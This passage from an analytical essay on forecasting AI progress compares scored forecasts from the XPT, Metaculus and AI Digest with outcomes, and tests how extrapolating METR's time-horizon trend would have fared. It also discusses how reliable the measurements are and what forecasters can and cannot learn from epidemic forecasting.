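General forecasting skill made some difference. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule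 does well on such questions, but it would have missed all four AI results.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Short-run accuracy also revealed little about whose long-range forecasts to trust. Its correlations with participants' estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. One possible reason is that 38 questions measure skill poorly. Noise in the accuracy scores shrinks a correlation:

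observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill)

If that share were a fifth, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people. So accurate forecasters may still differ from the rest in their long-range views, though such a difference wouldn't prove their views right.

More questions resolve in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

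### Other scored forecasts of AI

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but not by a statistically significant amount.

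XPT participants forecast too little spending on training. The computing result from Metaculus does not necessarily conflict with this, because those questions concerned the price-performance of chips and the world's top supercomputers. Many of those supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and Prieto doubts that they are very informative about AI. The number of papers over six months may likewise depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

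The open tournament gives weak evidence that skill carries over to AI. Forecasters averaged 0.70 on its questions, where higher is better and zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the whole range. In an earlier Metaculus series on AI, a selected group of the site's top forecasters and AI safety experts scored 1.77, still below the site's average of 2.17 for comparable questions on all subjects. The 1.77 is based on only 11 questions, which may have been easier than the tournament's.

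In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people, mostly the site's newsletter readers and social media followers, forecast AI progress only one year ahead, in 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
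| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (finding security flaws) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The second starting figure for two of the tests reflects OpenAI's o3 model, whose results came out while the survey was open. Epoch AI considers most of the benchmark forecasts good. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result was recorded as 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error to about 13 percentage points.

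On Cybench, some respondents said the test was hard but didn't extend its trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest dangerous abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, people argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Their median forecast of 88% was slightly above the share of problems that any model had solved in Epoch AI's own tests.

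The median revenue forecast was too low for two reasons. First, the survey's starting figure was out of date, because revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly half the error on a logarithmic scale. Second, revenue grew faster than forecast, rising 4.8-fold in a year. Many respondents who explained their forecasts had sensibly extended growth of two to three times a year, but growth sped up.

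Two participants' results bear on whether skill carries over. Peter Wildeford, whom Epoch AI describes as a regular top forecaster, finished 14th. Ajeya Cotra finished third, although the growth rates in her 2020 model had turned out much too low. She had learned a lot more about AI since 2020, and forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting thirty. Neither case is a proper test of skill, but Cotra's suggests that one bad long-range growth rate isn't a reason to dismiss someone's short-range forecasts.

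Survey respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast faster benchmark progress than those who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate over a year. Unfortunately, as in the XPT, the results did little to show which group has the better long-range view.

### What extending METR's curve would have predicted

Trend extrapolation beat the XPT's forecasters, so METR's time horizon is a useful test of how well extrapolation works on AI. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR also mentioned in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points.

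METR's update of January 2026 confirmed the faster pace and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. That would be 17-fold growth a year, well above the tenfold in the post's title, which corresponds to a doubling every 3.6 months. Later estimates are closer to tenfold a year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that METR's update of 20 November again found a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

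The table shows the horizons these rates would give, starting from OpenAI's o1 model, which had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the February measurement, which is for Claude Opus 4.6. The September measurement is for GPT-6 Astra, which Faisal says can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

| Assumed doubling time | February 2026 | September 2026 |
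|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 4 months | 7.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 3 months | 17 hours | 85 hours |
| **Measured** | **12 hours** | **about 40 hours** |

Extending the trend from the whole record since 2019 would have given a forecast that was too low by a factor of 4.5 in February and 7.5 in September. Extending the trend from the six recent data points would have been much more accurate. More data usually makes an estimated growth rate more reliable, but only if the rate stays the same. The hard part here was choosing which stretch of the curve to extend, and a forecaster who calculated compound growth perfectly could still choose the wrong one.

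The comparison is rough. It starts from a single model instead of a fitted trend, and METR changed its set of tasks between the measurements. It also covers a period when the faster rate continued. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, would by then use a large share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet, but the prediction also allows for one in 2027.

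### How reliable are the measurements?

The longest time horizons are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes a METR researcher calling the measurement "extremely noisy". To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

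METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. METR treats the time people take on each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

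These findings are compatible because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 shifts the trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. If the horizon doubles every four months, such an error changes the date of any milestone by about five months. An error that grew with task length would be worse because it would change the slope. For example, if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, recent horizons would be too short and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

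*WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8) in a separate series, which is similar to METR's growth rate, although its horizons for individual models are much longer. Its horizon for GPT-4 is 24 minutes, compared with METR's 4 minutes, and its horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, compared with METR's 12 hours.

However, a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

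If Fithian is right, AI progress sped up by more than the doubling times suggest. On METR's figures, the leading time horizon rose tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, mostly within the easy range. It then rose 18-fold in 14 months, in a range where each doubling was harder. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the later rise was 7.5-fold, still a faster pace than the earlier one.

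A trend that is accurate for one kind of work can also be a poor guide to others. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, the systems were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

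Naam finds a large gap between benchmark results and real work in software and research too. AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and both task lengths doubled every four months, performance on real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

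### How epidemics and AI progress differ

An epidemic slows as fewer people are left to infect. If the reproduction number starts at 1.5 and nothing else changes, new infections stop rising once a third of the susceptible people have caught the disease. An outbreak that has infected 0.1% of them and doubles every week needs about eight more doublings to get there, which takes somewhat longer than two months because growth slows on the way. Forecasters may not know exactly how many people are susceptible, but the number can't exceed the population.

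AI progress has no obvious maximum. Money, electricity, chips and training data could all limit it, but nobody knows when, and developers may find ways around a shortage. In 2022, several XPT teams thought spending was already close to its limit, but it kept rising quickly. AI can also help to improve itself, whereas infections make further infections harder.

Epidemic forecasters get much more practice than AI forecasters. Someone who forecasts cases two weeks ahead every week can check about 50 forecasts a year against results, and would have seen several waves rise and fall within a few years of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In AI, METR's time horizon doubles only about three times a year, and XPT participants waited two to three years for their first results. AI progress has not yet gone through a complete cycle, so forecasters have had no chance to learn what its peak looks like.

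Rising infections lead people to avoid contact and governments to impose restrictions, which slows the spread. By contrast, rising AI capability has so far mostly attracted more customers and investment, though that could change. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive called in 2026 for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. Forecasting AI progress may therefore involve much the same problem as guessing the date of a lockdown.

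Measurements of epidemics and AI also fail in different ways. Reported cases miss many infections, but when testing stays the same, a flattening curve usually means that the epidemic is slowing. A benchmark score flattens as it approaches 100%, whether or not AI progress slows. If a system improves from 50% to 90%, its odds of answering correctly rise ninefold, from 1:1 to 9:1. Another ninefold rise brings the score only to 98.8%. The second gain looks much smaller because of the percentage scale, and after that the test can hardly measure further progress.

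### Which habits should carry over?

The arithmetic of compounding is the same for infections and computing power, so the habit of working out doublings should help with both. Revising a forecast quickly when the data change should also help with both. In Germany, people beat the epidemic models mainly by adjusting faster after the peak. Someone who had replaced METR's seven-month doubling time with a shorter one as new models came out would have avoided much of the error in the September forecast.

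Knowledge of AI doesn't make this habit unnecessary. METR's own staff had not expected substantial acceleration before they investigated Anthropic, according to thezvi.

Combining several people's forecasts should help too, as it did in the XPT, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares. Adding more people doesn't always help much either. In the Metaculus tournament, where 25 to 100 people answered each question, accuracy did not improve with the number of forecasters.

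Expecting growth to turn soon is riskier. The habit makes sense in epidemics, where forecasters who extended the rise overshot the peak, but in AI it could have led to large underestimates. Suppose a forecaster in December 2024 had correctly put the doubling time at four months but expected each doubling to take 20% longer than the one before. By September 2026 the horizon would have reached about 10 hours, a quarter of what METR found. Growth in AI may well slow eventually, but forecasters need evidence about when, which experience with epidemics doesn't provide.

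Forecasting from past frequency has similar limits. It works well for rare events such as the use of a nuclear weapon, and superforecasters are good at it. But no AI system had come close to an Olympiad gold medal by 2022, so the past record alone would have made one by 2025 look very unlikely. The trend in AI capabilities was more informative than a list of past achievements.

Epidemic forecasters often estimate deaths from earlier cases by assuming a fixed ratio and delay. This went wrong in Britain when vaccination changed the ratio, and assuming a fixed link between benchmarks and AI's wider effects would be even less reliable. The AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks but forecast only half the actual revenue. In the earlier Metaculus tournament, benchmark forecasts were too low while economic forecasts were, if anything, slightly too high. A forecaster who used one of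 these periods to learn how benchmark scores relate to economic results would have made the wrong correction in the other.
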